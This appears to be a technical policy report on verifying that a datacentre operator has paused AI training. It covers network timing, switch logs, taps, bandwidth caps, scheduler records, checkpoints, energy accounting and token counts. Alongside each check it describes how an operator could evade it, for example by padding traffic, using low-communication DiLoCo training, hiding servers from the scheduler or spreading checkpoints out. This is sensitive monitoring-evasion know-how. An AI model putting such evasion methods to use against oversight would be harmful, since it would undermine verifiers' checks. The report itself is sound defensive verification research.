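Timing separates the first two rows better than volume does. *SARA* (2026) treats cache transfers from many independent prefill machines as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random. If a period averages n transfers, the count typically varies by about √n. A hall averaging 400 transfers a second would usually stay within about 20 of that, or 5%, whereas gradient traffic can go from almost nothing to full speed and back in every iteration. Real requests don't fit this model perfectly, and *Prefill-as-a-Service* warns of bursts, but a rush of users wouldn't hit every machine at the same instant and repeat every 6.2 seconds.

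The direction of traffic and the choice of partners can also help distinguish inference from training. The cache travels only from prefill to decode, while each copy of the model in a gradient exchange sends as much as it receives. A prefill machine may send its next cache to any decode machine that has room, but machines in a training job exchange data with the same partners for weeks. Reinforcement learning complicates this because the operator also has to copy new weights to the machines that generate text.

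### Reconstructing training from switch records

Jiang and colleagues showed that a network's owner can find training jobs without access to the jobs themselves. They built LLMPrism for a cloud platform whose customers don't reveal how they use the GPUs they rent, and the platform has used it since October 2024. LLMPrism needs only a map of which GPU is in which machine and a list of data transfers recorded at the switches, with the sender, receiver, start time, size and duration of each.

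LLMPrism first puts any two GPUs that exchange data into the same group. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, since traffic inside a machine doesn't pass through a switch. Each merged group should be one job.

The next step is to divide each pair's transfers into iterations. Gaps between transfers are much shorter within an iteration than between iterations, so an abrupt change in their length shows where to divide. Transfers of a single size indicate intermediate results passing from one group of layers to the next, while transfers of several sizes indicate gradients. LLMPrism corrects mistakes in this classification by applying the rule that if accelerator A averages gradients with B, and B with C, then A must also do so with C. The end of each gradient exchange marks the end of an iteration.

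Using one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the program found 19 training jobs, which the internal teams that ran them confirmed. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it classified every communicating pair correctly, compared with 96% before the correction step. Its timeline for one job matched the job's own logs to within 0.3%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the program only on training, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate for serving. Nobody in the tests was trying to hide anything. In a hall with separate prefill and decode machines, the program's first step would probably merge the whole hall into one "job", because any prefill machine may contact any decode machine. A verifier would have to add a test for a regular rhythm shared by all the machines, then try it on a live service.

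Simpler records, such as byte counts from switches, are less useful. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports traffic on a working cluster where a single customer develops language models. The switches counted bytes but did not record which job sent them. Around the peak of one job, traffic between the switches and the machines in one section of the cluster ranged from 254.5 to 626.9 GB/s, but another job on six machines was using the same switches. For a second job that spanned two sections, counters were available for only one. The telemetry's 60-second resolution also smooths out bursts shorter than a second.

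As with the accelerators' counters, a cloud host could use detailed transfer records to check a tenant, but an operator that owns its switches could edit the records before anyone checked them.

### Taps on the cables

A tap removes the need to trust the operator's switches. On an optical cable, a passive splitter diverts a little of the light to a second fibre and has no software to tamper with. A device at the end of that fibre could record only the volume and timing of the traffic, which encryption wouldn't hide.

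A claim that the cluster is idle is simple to test, because idle machines exchange little beyond routine management messages. If the operator claims that the cluster is only serving inference, the verifier would look for bursts that start and stop together on many cables. It wouldn't need to tap every cable. As with current probes, tapping about 60 randomly chosen servers would give a 95% chance of including at least one from a job that uses 5% of the cluster, but recognising a shared rhythm takes several taps on the same job.

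The operator could fill the gaps between bursts with meaningless data, much as some sites fill the gaps in their power draw. It would then have to explain why machines that only answer questions keep their connections full. The verifier could check that explanation with the taps that Baker and colleagues propose, which log random samples of everything that enters or leaves an accelerator or server. Because these taps carry sensitive data, both sides would need to inspect them, as they would current probes. The verifier would also have to make sure the machines had no other way to exchange large amounts of data.

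In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) place the taps at the edge of the cluster instead. Their device hashes everything that passes between the cluster and the outside world. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

This wouldn't detect a training run that stays inside the cluster. It is meant to make a hidden run much less useful by stopping the operator from secretly getting the results out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. That estimate doesn't cover equipping a real site, where the device would have to keep up with all the traffic to and from customers.

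### A cap on bandwidth between groups

A verifier could make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into groups of 128 chips. Connections within a group would keep their full speed, but each group's connection to anything outside it would carry only one megabit per second.

They chose this limit to account for efficient training methods. They assume an operator could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress each exchange a hundredfold, which would reduce the 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. Slowing even that training by a factor of about a hundred requires a cap near 131 KB/s. One megabit per second is 125 KB/s, still more than the 85 KB/s that the text requires.

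An operator might try to get around the cap by putting different layers of a model in different groups, so that only intermediate results have to pass between groups. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model designed for this could process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second.

A single group could still train a model on its own. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip assumed earlier, 128 chips would need about 62 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations but 23 days for one of 10²³. The cap therefore rules out the largest training runs but not fine-tuning.

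The cap also creates practical problems for an honest operator. Loading Llama 3.1 405B through a 1 Mb/s connection would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Gradients could also pass during these windows. The verifier should keep the windows short and, where possible, open them only for incoming data, since an operator loading a model doesn't need to send one out. Services that produce images or video may need more capacity than the cap allows.

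A service that runs prefill and decode on separate machines would also have to keep them in the same group, because one eight-chip server running MiniMax-M2.5 can produce 60,000 times as much data as the cap allows. But the design in *Prefill-as-a-Service* puts them in different data centres. In its case study, calculated from measurements of an internal model with a trillion weights, 32 prefill GPUs send an average of 13 Gb/s to another site. An operator using this design would need to reorganise its service before accepting the cap.

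Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as high and think it could be ready in less than two years. They give no cost estimate, but they expect the networking equipment to be cheap to develop because existing technology needs only small changes. They think physical security could be expensive. Inspectors and cameras would have to confirm the position of the switches, and each group might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone would defeat the cap.

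### Training that rarely communicates

Any check on traffic depends on the need to exchange gradients in every iteration. A family of methods based on DiLoCo, a technique that Google researchers published in 2023, removes that need. Several groups of chips start from the same weights w, and each trains alone for H iterations. Group r ends with weights w_r. The groups then average how far each has moved and apply the result:

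w_new = w − α × [(w − w₁) + … + (w − w_R)] ÷ R

Here R is the number of groups and α is a step size. With α = 1, this is the average of the groups' weights. The groups communicate once every H iterations instead of after each one.

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, is the largest model trained this way over the internet, according to its developers in March 2026, though a company could have trained a larger one privately. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that processed about 1.1 trillion tokens on up to 20 groups of GPUs at a time, each with at least eight B200s. Each group trained for 30 iterations, which took 20 minutes, then sent a compressed update. Compression reduced the update from 288 GB to about 2 GB by keeping only one value in 64 and using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position.

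The exchange seems to reduce efficiency only slightly. It took an average of 70 seconds, so the chips were training for 1,200 of every 1,270 seconds, or 94.5% of the time, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion weights. Lidin and colleagues say that they kept each node within 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, but those limits are hard to reconcile with a 70-second exchange. If the limits applied to a whole group, uploading 2 GB and downloading the updates of 19 others would take over 12 minutes, and the chips would be training only about 62% of the time. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU.

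Covenant-72B also performed respectably. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. The run was small by current standards. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Covenant-72B needed roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 0.5% of a 10²⁶-operation run.

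Such a run would be very hard to find from network traffic. One group uploads about 12 Mb/s averaged over a round, a five-thousandth of what a prefill server for MiniMax-M2.5 can send. A one-minute record like those LLMPrism uses would usually contain no exchange.

Under the proposed cap of 1 Mb/s, uploading 2 GB would still take 4.4 hours, making each round at least 13 times as long. If every group also had to download all the other groups' updates through its own capped connection, as in Covenant's design, a round would take about 240 times as long. An outside server that combined the updates first could reduce the download. The cap could therefore plausibly slow this method a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart intend, but that isn't assured. They expect to have to revise the cap as methods improve.

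Developers may adopt these methods for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, is mainly about keeping a run going when chips fail. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one in the background after each iteration, so the whole model never crosses the network at once. Groups of chips also don't wait for each other. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the cluster did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training and matched its quality on models of up to 9 billion weights. Nobody has published such a result at frontier scale, but on a large, unreliable cluster the method might make training faster rather than slower.

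Within each group, however, the chips still exchange data in every iteration, as in ordinary training. That traffic avoids the switches only if the group fits inside one server or one rack with direct links. At the 16 bytes per weight that the Samsung SDS job needed, a model with a trillion weights takes 16 TB of memory. That would fill about 89 B200s with 180 GB each, more than the 72 chips that direct links join in one of NVIDIA's GB200 racks. Unless the operator moved some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory, as Covenant's groups did, each group would need at least two racks, and a tap on the cables between them could pick up the regular bursts of ordinary training.

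## Checking job-scheduler and storage records

Power, counters and traffic can show that a cluster is probably training, but not which run it is working on. The cluster's own records list each job's name, owner, machines and hours, so they are the most direct way to check a claim that a named run has stopped. However, they are easy to falsify because the operator's own software writes them.

### What a scheduler records

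Many people share a cluster, and a program called a scheduler assigns their jobs to servers. A user submits a job and states how many servers it needs. The scheduler queues the job until enough servers are free, then starts it and records when it ends.

Slurm, a widely used free scheduler, can store a record of every job in a database. SchedMD's *sacct*, a manual page from the company that develops Slurm, describes the command that reads these records. It lists more than 100 fields, of which a verifier would mainly want these:

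| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| JobID, JobName, User | Which job it was and who ran it |
| NodeList | The servers it ran on |
| Start, End | When it began and stopped |
| State, ExitCode | How it ended: for example completed, failed, cancelled or out of time |
| Restarts | How often the scheduler restarted it |
| Suspended | How long it spent suspended |
| MaxDiskWrite | The most data that any one of its tasks wrote |
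| ConsumedEnergy | Its energy use, accurate only if it had its servers to itself |

Kubernetes, the other common choice, suits online services better. It runs programs in units called pods and tries to keep as many copies running as the operator has requested. For each pod it records the server, the start time, the exit code and the number of restarts. Deleting a pod also deletes this record, so people can read it later only if the operator has exported it. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes a separate log of who did what on the cluster and when, but the operator chooses which actions it includes.

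### How training and serving appear in the records

A large training run occupies a fixed block of servers for weeks. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster-management software company Lablup, covers 73 days on a cluster of 63 servers, with eight B200s each, that was training a language model with 102 billion weights. Each training session needed 60 servers, and the scheduler started it only when it could assign all 60 at once. These sessions occupied the cluster about 96.6% of the time, and the longest lasted 9.3 days. Because only three servers were spare, the run used nearly the same machines throughout.

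Large runs also break down often. This one stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, or about once every 56 hours. Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. A run may therefore appear in the records as a series of jobs on the same servers. If each restart gets a new job number, the Restarts field stays at zero, and the verifier has to recognise the run by its servers and timing. Automatic restarts on Lablup's cluster typically began 11 minutes after the previous attempt ended. Only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand got as far as training, so a job record alone doesn't prove that training took place.

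Large jobs stand out in the Slurm records from the 800-GPU cluster described in *SAKURAONE*. Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of all jobs but accounted for 73.3% of the GPU time. Among jobs on 17 to 32 servers, 13.6% ran for more than a week.

How a job ended is much less informative. Cancelled jobs accounted for 73.5% of GPU time on that cluster, because researchers set a generous limit and stop a run once it has converged or is no longer productive. A cancellation when a pause was announced is consistent with the operator's claim, but the record would look the same if the run had already finished its useful work.

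Serving usually appears as many small jobs, each holding one copy of the model. The number of copies rises and falls with demand, and one copy can fail without stopping the others. This description is inferred from how such services work, because neither Lablup nor *SAKURAONE* traces a serving job. An operator with spare machines might also keep the number of copies constant, so long duration is weak evidence of training. A large block of servers that repeatedly stops and restarts together is much stronger evidence.

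### Securing copies and counting servers

Inspectors should first copy the job records, before the operator has any reason to change them. Slurm never deletes these records by default, according to *slurmdbd.conf*, SchedMD's manual page for the database settings. However, the operator can set Slurm to delete them after a period as short as 12 hours, and Slurm archives deleted records only if the operator turns that on. Inspectors should be just as quick to copy the scripts that launched the jobs. Slurm stores these scripts only if the operator has set it to, and a mailing-list post, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, describes a new option to delete them separately from the job records.

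Inspectors need the scheduler's whole database because the standard command omits many records. By default, it shows only jobs since midnight, on one cluster, and only the latest record of a job that restarted under the same job number. An ordinary user sees only their own jobs. Inspectors should copy the storage system's logs at the same time.

The next step is to list every server by serial number, from a walk through the halls and not from the scheduler. SchedMD's *sreport* describes how Slurm then divides up the time:

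servers × hours = allocated + idle + planned + down + planned down

Allocated servers are running a job or reserved for one. Planned servers are empty while a waiting job can't yet start. Down servers are broken or out of service, and planned down includes servers that are under maintenance or switched off.

Suppose inspectors count 1,000 servers. Over an 11-day pause, these should account for 264,000 machine-hours. If Slurm's records account for only 248,160, the missing 15,840 machine-hours equal 60 servers for the whole pause. The operator could have removed those servers from Slurm before the pause and run them by hand. Slurm's own total would still balance, because it counts a server only while that server is registered with Slurm, so inspectors would need their own count to find the gap.

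Each category also needs an on-site check. A server listed as in "maintenance" may be switched on and training. One listed as idle may also be working, since an administrator can log in and start a program without using the scheduler. An allocated server may be doing something other than what its job name suggests. On Lablup's cluster, for example, staff kept suspect servers out of the large run by giving them small placeholder jobs. One server had these jobs for the entire time it was missing from the run.

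Gaps in the records don't necessarily mean cheating. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) analyses a public trace from 17 clusters and could match only 47.1% of its 77.8 million execution records to records of scheduling delays. Almost every active GPU pod had the status "Unknown". An operator's internal records may be more complete than a trace released for research. Before the pause starts, the verifier should still ask the operator for a week of records that balance, so that both sides know how large the ordinary gaps are.

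### Checkpoints after the claimed stop

A training run that never saves a checkpoint loses all its progress at the next breakdown, so an operator can't easily avoid saving checkpoints. Lablup detected 523 checkpoints in 55 days, without opening any files, by marking the times when the cluster wrote more than 20 GB/s to shared storage.

During the main phase of training, the checkpoints came a median of 2.23 hours apart, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes. Each took roughly 20 to 30 seconds and wrote about 1.3 TB. At the typical intervals for each phase, 523 checkpoints would span about 1,185 hours of training. That is close to the 1,294 hours in the training software's logs, so this simple rule probably missed few checkpoints.

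The size of a saved model is another clue. A 1.3 TB copy of a model with 102 billion weights takes up nearly 13 bytes per weight, while a copy for serving typically needs one or two. Most of the difference is optimiser state, which only training uses.

The inspectors should plot all writes to storage after the claimed stop. One last checkpoint around that time is normal. Further writes of equal size at regular intervals would be strong evidence against the operator's claim, because a backup or a copied dataset is unlikely to produce the same volume every two hours and 13 minutes. If the inspectors find a suspicious checkpoint, they should open it and read the number of training steps completed. The file's date is weaker evidence, because copying a file can change its date and an administrator can set it to anything.

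Finding no such writes is less conclusive. An operator could spread each checkpoint over the whole interval, which would lower the rate to about 0.16 GB/s, far below Lablup's threshold. The daily total would still be around 14 TB, so inspectors should also add up the volume. The operator could also save checkpoints to the drives inside the servers. They would fit easily, since Lablup's servers wrote an average of about 20 GB each per checkpoint and each server in *SAKURAONE* has about 30 TB of its own flash storage. This data would never reach shared storage, so inspectors would have to examine the servers' drives too. Fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model may write files too small to notice.

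### A free block that uses too much energy

The last step is to compare the records with metered energy. Researchers already combine the two on supercomputers. *Run your HPC jobs in Eco-Mode* (2024) reconstructed the power draw of individual jobs on the Marconi100 supercomputer by matching each job's start and end times with readings from its servers at 20-second intervals. Zasadziński, Muntés-Mulero and colleagues studied job histories and power patterns on a machine with about 3,300 servers in *Mistral Supercomputer Job History Analysis* (2018).

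Power readings can be coarse if the question is about totals. *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation* (2024) describes a study at NREL, a US energy laboratory, that averaged each job's power over 15 minutes. This oversimplifies any one job, but the errors even out across the whole system. Power readings could also help a verifier who doubts the job list. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) used a single power sensor to identify programs running on an entire rack.

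Suppose that the records show a block of 60 servers, each with eight H100s, as free throughout an 11-day pause, and that the block has its own trusted meter. At 1.86 kW per idle server, the figure that Latif and colleagues measured, it should have used

60 × 1.86 kW × 264 hours ≈ 29.5 MWh

The meter shows 60.0 MWh. A server that is training a language model draws 6.06 kW more than an idle one, so the extra 30.5 MWh would be enough for

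30,500 kWh ÷ 6.06 kW ≈ 5,030 machine-hours

That is about three and a half days of training on all 60 servers.

The verifier should first consider innocent explanations. Programs left loaded on the chips would raise the idle draw, but even an extra 75 watts per chip, as on the L40S, would explain only 9.5 MWh. A meter error of 5% would explain another 3 MWh, leaving about 18 MWh unexplained. Engineers might have run stress tests on repaired servers without using the scheduler, and such tests draw as much power as training.

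The timing of power use and the storage logs can help inspectors tell training from a stress test. Hourly power readings would show about 112 kW when the block was idle and 475 kW when it was training at full power. Inspectors could then check the logs for writes during the busy hours. At Lablup's usual interval, three and a half days of training would have produced about 38 checkpoints, while a stress test would have produced none.

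A meter for the whole site would probably have missed the hidden job, which would have added only 1.6% to the idle load of a site with 12,500 such servers. The scheduler's records narrow the search by showing which servers should be idle. However, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the job could have done only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of a very large training run.

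### Records the operator can't rewrite later

Slurm includes a command for editing some fields, such as a job's comment and one of its exit codes, and anyone with the database password could probably change much more. The operator can rule out later changes by committing to its records as it writes them. Every hour, it computes

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ, sₜ)

and sends the result to the verifier. Here H is a cryptographic hash function, rₜ is the hour's records, and sₜ is a secret random number that stops anyone from working out the records by testing likely guesses. If the operator later changes one record, the hash for that hour and every later hour will no longer match. An 11-day pause needs 264 hashes, or about 8 kB in total, and they reveal nothing about the jobs.

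The operator can still falsify a record when first writing it, but this is much harder than editing a database the night before an inspection. It has to write the false record within the hour, before it knows which servers the inspectors will ask about, and the record has to match readings from a meter the operator doesn't control.

Shavit would apply a similar idea to the records of weights that chips save for inspection. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how it produced those weights.

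An operator could do a weaker version of this with its ordinary checkpoints. When it stops a run, it sends the verifier the hash of the last checkpoint. When it resumes the run, an inspector confirms that the job loads the same file, then reruns the training up to the next checkpoint and checks that the weights match, allowing for rounding differences. If the operator had secretly continued the run and later swapped in the more advanced weights, rerunning the stretch of training that contained the swap would not produce matching weights.

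Rerunning one stretch between checkpoints on Lablup's cluster would take about 1,070 GPU-hours, so a verifier would have enough compute to check only some stretches and might miss the swap. Measuring how far the weights move from each checkpoint to the next would take less compute. Eleven days of hidden progress should produce an unusually large jump, though this would need testing. Neither check helps if the operator keeps the secretly trained model separate.

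### Re-running declared jobs

An operator could also list a training job under a harmless name, such as "evaluation". Baker and colleagues propose rerunning a sample of the declared jobs, which could catch this. Serving jobs need a different version of this test because their output depends on what users ask.

Sampling machine-hours at random would work much better than sampling jobs from the list, because most jobs are small. If disguised training took up 5% of all machine-hours, a random sample of 59 machine-hours would have a 95% chance of including some of it. The verifier would then rerun part of whichever job held each chosen server at that time. With the mix of jobs in *SAKURAONE*, 59 jobs chosen from the list would include only about two that used 17 or more servers, while 59 choices by GPU time would select such jobs about 43 times.

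The verifier can rerun a job only if the operator has kept its code, input data and random settings, so the agreement should say how long to keep them. A successful rerun shows only that the declared job was real. The server could have done other work at the same time, so the verifier should also compare the energy used by the rerun with what the server used during the original job.

### Asking the staff

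False records have to match what the people who run the cluster remember, and a large job involves many people. Five organisations worked together on Lablup's cluster: a cloud operator, the model's developer, Lablup, the chip maker and the storage supplier. They shared one monitoring system and needed several teams to trace a fault that had made training take more than eight hours to start. Staff at any of the five might have noticed a 60-server run continuing through a declared pause, and most of them didn't work for the developer. A company that does everything itself has fewer outside witnesses.

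Inspectors should interview people separately and ask about details that the records can confirm, such as who was on call on a certain night, which server failed and who restarted the job. Storage and network engineers may be especially useful, since they can notice a heavy load without knowing what the job is for. Because loyal employees may lie, interviews are most useful when they turn up something inspectors can check.

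An employee who knows of a hidden run also needs a way to report it without going through the operator, and legal protection from being fired or sued. The employee might name a particular job, row of servers and date, which inspectors can check against the committed records, meter readings and storage logs rather than relying on the employee's word alone. Inspectors should request the same records for a dozen other rows at the same time, so that the operator can't work out what prompted the request or who might have made the report.

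## Confirming that a busy cluster is only serving

A cluster that answers customers' requests is busy even when its operator is honest, so high power draw and full memory don't show whether it is also training. To support a claim that the cluster only serves, a verifier has to account for the work the machines did and find out who received the results. This is difficult because developers routinely move machines between serving and training every day, and a large part of modern training consists of running inference, as serving does.

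### Machines that change roles overnight

DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reproduces the Chinese developer DeepSeek's unusually detailed account of its serving from noon on 27 February 2025 to noon the next day. The V3 and R1 models together occupied 278 servers at peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight H800 accelerators. When demand falls at night, DeepSeek moves servers from serving to research and training. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which carries the same account, reports that DeepSeek built a mechanism for this.

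The difference between peak and average leaves

(278 − 226.75) × 24 = 1,230 server-hours a day

for other work, or about 18% of what 278 servers could do. Take again the imaginary cluster of 100,000 accelerators that needs 29 days for 10²⁶ operations. If it trained only in gaps of that size, the run would take about 157 days. A much smaller run could finish during a short pause.

DeepSeek also serves in the same number formats it trains in, so counters that measure activity by number format wouldn't reveal that a server had switched between training and serving.

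Some schedulers automate these loans. *Aryl* (2022) describes one that lends idle serving machines to training when traffic is low and reclaims them when traffic rises. Any training job still on a reclaimed server has to stop. The scheduler limits this disruption by favoring elastic jobs, which can release servers at short notice and continue on fewer machines.

A server can switch from training to serving very quickly. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the development of two language models, describes a control program that can start serving a new model in seconds. Starting a large training job takes longer, and on Lablup's cluster automatic restarts typically began 11 minutes after the previous attempt ended. An operator could therefore clear training off a server in the time it takes an inspector to sign in at the gate.

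Inspections during office hours would miss an operator that trained for eight hours every night. Seven unannounced visits at random hours would have a 1 − (2/3)⁷ = 94% chance of catching training at least once, but only if the operator couldn't switch back to serving before the inspector checked. The verifier therefore needs meters or probes that record continuously, and job records that the operator has committed to hour by hour. The inspector can then examine the previous night's readings during a visit.

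### Serving that feeds training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, called rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. The developer then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this takes so much generation because the developer has to keep producing new rollouts as the model changes with every update, whereas pre-training works through a fixed body of text.

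In published measurements, generation takes from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths of training. *SRT* (2026) found that rollouts took 65% of training time on average across four algorithms, in experiments with a small model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can take 70% of the computing when answers may run to 16,000 tokens. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. In a short first stage, generation took 37% of the time for a model with 8 billion weights and 23% for one with 30 billion. In the main stage, where answers grew much longer, the shares were 80.8% and 86.6%.

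That main stage used 1,697 GPU-hours. The project's other training stages used 327 in total, not counting the original pre-training of the existing models it started from. An observer who checked one of these GPUs at a random moment would usually have found it doing inference.

Other kinds of serving help training without changing any weights at the time. A developer can have one model write text and later train another on it, or test a new model on a large set of questions to decide whether to continue a training run. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a system in which one serving program handles customers' requests, internal use, automated evaluations and rollouts. A verifier who recognises the program on a server therefore can't tell from that alone what it is being used for.

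The operator should state who receives the cluster's output. If the operator claims only that no weights change in a hall, it could still generate rollouts there for a training run elsewhere, which a claim that the hall serves only outside customers would rule out. OpenAI's September pause covered internal inference as well as reinforcement learning, so it was stricter in this respect than a pause of weight updates alone.

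### What a reinforcement learning run still reveals

When the same chips generate and train, generation has to stop for the update. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) measured updates of about 104 to 115 seconds on 64 H200s with a model of 14 billion weights. In the main stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, the typical step took 462 seconds for the smaller model, including 89 seconds for everything except generation, and 889 seconds for the larger model, including 119 seconds for everything except generation.

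These intervals are long enough to detect but easy to miss in a site's power. Suppose that a verifier analyses five-minute windows, as Kimpson and colleagues do with their tracker. If the 770 seconds of generation in the larger model's step run without a break, the chance that a randomly placed window contains no update at all is

(770 − 300) ÷ 889 ≈ 53%

Most of the other windows would contain only part of an update, but the tracker looks for a line that lasts the full five minutes. The verifier would do better to analyse shorter windows and check whether suspicious ones recur every eight or fifteen minutes.

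A current probe seems more promising. The hidden training episodes that Kimpson's monitor detected lasted from five seconds to four minutes, a range that includes the length of these updates. But neither those recordings nor the simulation of site power includes reinforcement learning, and no published detector appears to have been properly tested on this case.

Some systems, such as *CTRL* (2026), also remove the separate update phase by running training and generation on the same GPUs at the same time. The closest published test is probably Kimpson's co-location experiment, which ran training and serving as two programs on one GPU. The signature check flagged every window, whether training was meant to take a quarter, half or three quarters of the chip's time, but each share was tested only once.

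Many large systems run training and generation on separate machines. The training machines send new weights to the generating machines after each update, and the generating machines never compute a gradient. *RollArt* (2025) describes such a system split across two clusters. If the verifier monitors only the generating cluster, every test for gradients or weight updates will correctly find nothing, even though the system is training.

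The remaining sign of training there is the arrival of new weights. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which all the generating machines stop, overwrite the old weights and wait for the slowest to finish. In the Laguna system, each delivery also clears the KV cache. Copies of the model that were partway through an answer should then have to process its text again, which would produce a burst of prefill on all of them at once. Copies that serve unrelated customers do not need to pause together every few minutes.

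Engineers are shortening this pause and reducing the amount of data sent. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports that early systems took tens of minutes to pass on new weights, while its own system, built for a trillion-weight model, takes less than a second. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cuts the data to as little as about a hundredth without changing the result.

The volume would still stand out. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 TB, or 20 GB after a hundredfold reduction. If each copy of the model receives 20 GB per 15-minute step, its incoming traffic averages 22 MB/s, about 260 times the incoming text in the Llama example, where 128 chips took in 85 KB/s. A cap of 1 Mb/s on each group of chips would make a single 20 GB delivery take 44 hours.

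A cluster that is only serving also loads weights when it starts another copy of a model or releases a new version. But copies that start in the morning all load the same file, and new versions should be rare. The operator can give the verifier a hash of every model it serves, and would then need to explain any delivery of weights that don't match one of those hashes.

### Counting tokens at both ends

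Besides checking for signs of training, a verifier can ask for evidence that serving explains the machines' time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It is meant to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

A serving cluster's work is most naturally measured in tokens. The operator's software counts the tokens the cluster generates, and the verifier compares that count with the number of tokens that left the building. The two numbers would differ if some of the text went to a training cluster or to nobody.

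The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a cluster could supply the second count. They note that services usually send a chat answer one token at a time, each in a wrapper of about 200 bytes. A service that delivered 160 billion tokens a day this way would send out about 32 TB, or 370 MB/s on average, so the volume of traffic provides a rough check. The auditor can make a finer check by testing 3,200 of the device's hashes at random, which gives a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

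The two counts won't match exactly even if the operator is honest. Reasoning models generate long hidden passages that customers pay for but don't see, staff use the models, and some users cancel an answer halfway. The operator should list these tokens separately by category, with the reason for each.

An operator hiding training would want to overstate how many tokens it served, because the invented tokens would account for machine time spent on training. A dishonest provider that charges by the token also has reason to overstate them, so the verifier can borrow methods from billing research. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) reviews audits of hidden reasoning tokens and tests that detect misreported use over a series of queries. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) proposes hash chains that tie a provider to its token log, much like the committed job records. The verifier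 can also use customers' bills, which the operator can't easily rewrite. Bills don't cover free services, though, and the verifier should check who the largest customers are, because an operator could set up customers of its own and sell rollouts to itself.

### A balance for one day

DeepSeek's day provides most of the figures for a worked example. Its 226.75 servers were in use for

226.75 × 24 = 5,442 server-hours

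According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027 at R1's prices. Those prices were $2.19 per million output tokens, $0.55 per million uncached prompt tokens and $0.14 per million cached prompt tokens. Suppose the log records 160 billion output tokens, 300 billion uncached prompt tokens and 333 billion cached ones, which would produce this revenue.

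LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) shows how much work that represents. The group reproduced DeepSeek's serving system on 12 servers with eight H100s each, using separate servers for prefill and decode. It reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per server, which are best read as the speeds of a prefill server and a decode server. Reading from the cache takes little computing, so the log accounts for roughly

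300 × 10⁹ ÷ (52,300 × 3,600) + 160 × 10⁹ ÷ (22,300 × 3,600) ≈ 1,593 + 1,993 = 3,586 server-hours

That leaves 1,856 server-hours, or 34% of the total, that the token count doesn't account for. This gap isn't suspicious in itself, because a live service keeps spare capacity for sudden demand and rarely runs at benchmark speed. The online-serving GPUs that Lei and colleagues observed were waiting for 61% of their loaded time.

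A verifier who knew the revenue but not the split of tokens could draw no conclusion, because the same revenue could have come entirely from new prompts. That would have taken 5,427 server-hours and left almost nothing unexplained.

Energy use should show whether the unexplained hours were idle. The H100 server that Latif and colleagues measured drew 1.86 kW when idle and between 4.68 and 7.92 kW during different kinds of training. We assume that a serving machine could draw any amount in that range.

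| What the servers did | Energy for the day |
|---|---|
| Served at 4.68 kW for 3,586 hours, idle for the rest | 20.2 MWh |
| Served at 7.92 kW for 3,586 hours, idle for the rest | 31.9 MWh |
| Served at 4.68 kW for 3,586 hours, trained at 7.92 kW for the rest | 31.5 MWh |

The cheating site in the last row uses less energy than an honest site might. The range for serving power is so wide that the meter readings can't rule out that a site was training during all of the unexplained hours.

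The verifier can narrow the range by measuring servers while inspectors watch them serve. Suppose this gives 6 kW, with an uncertainty of 5% either way. The energy for serving is then uncertain by 2.15 MWh from top to bottom. Since a training server draws 6.06 kW more than an idle one, that could conceal

2,150 kWh ÷ 6.06 kW ≈ 355 server-hours

or 6.5% of the day's total. An uncertainty of 5% is optimistic but not absurd. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the energy per operation agreed to within 2–3%. The mix of prompts on a live service changes all the time, however, and an operator that controls clock speeds can change the power too.

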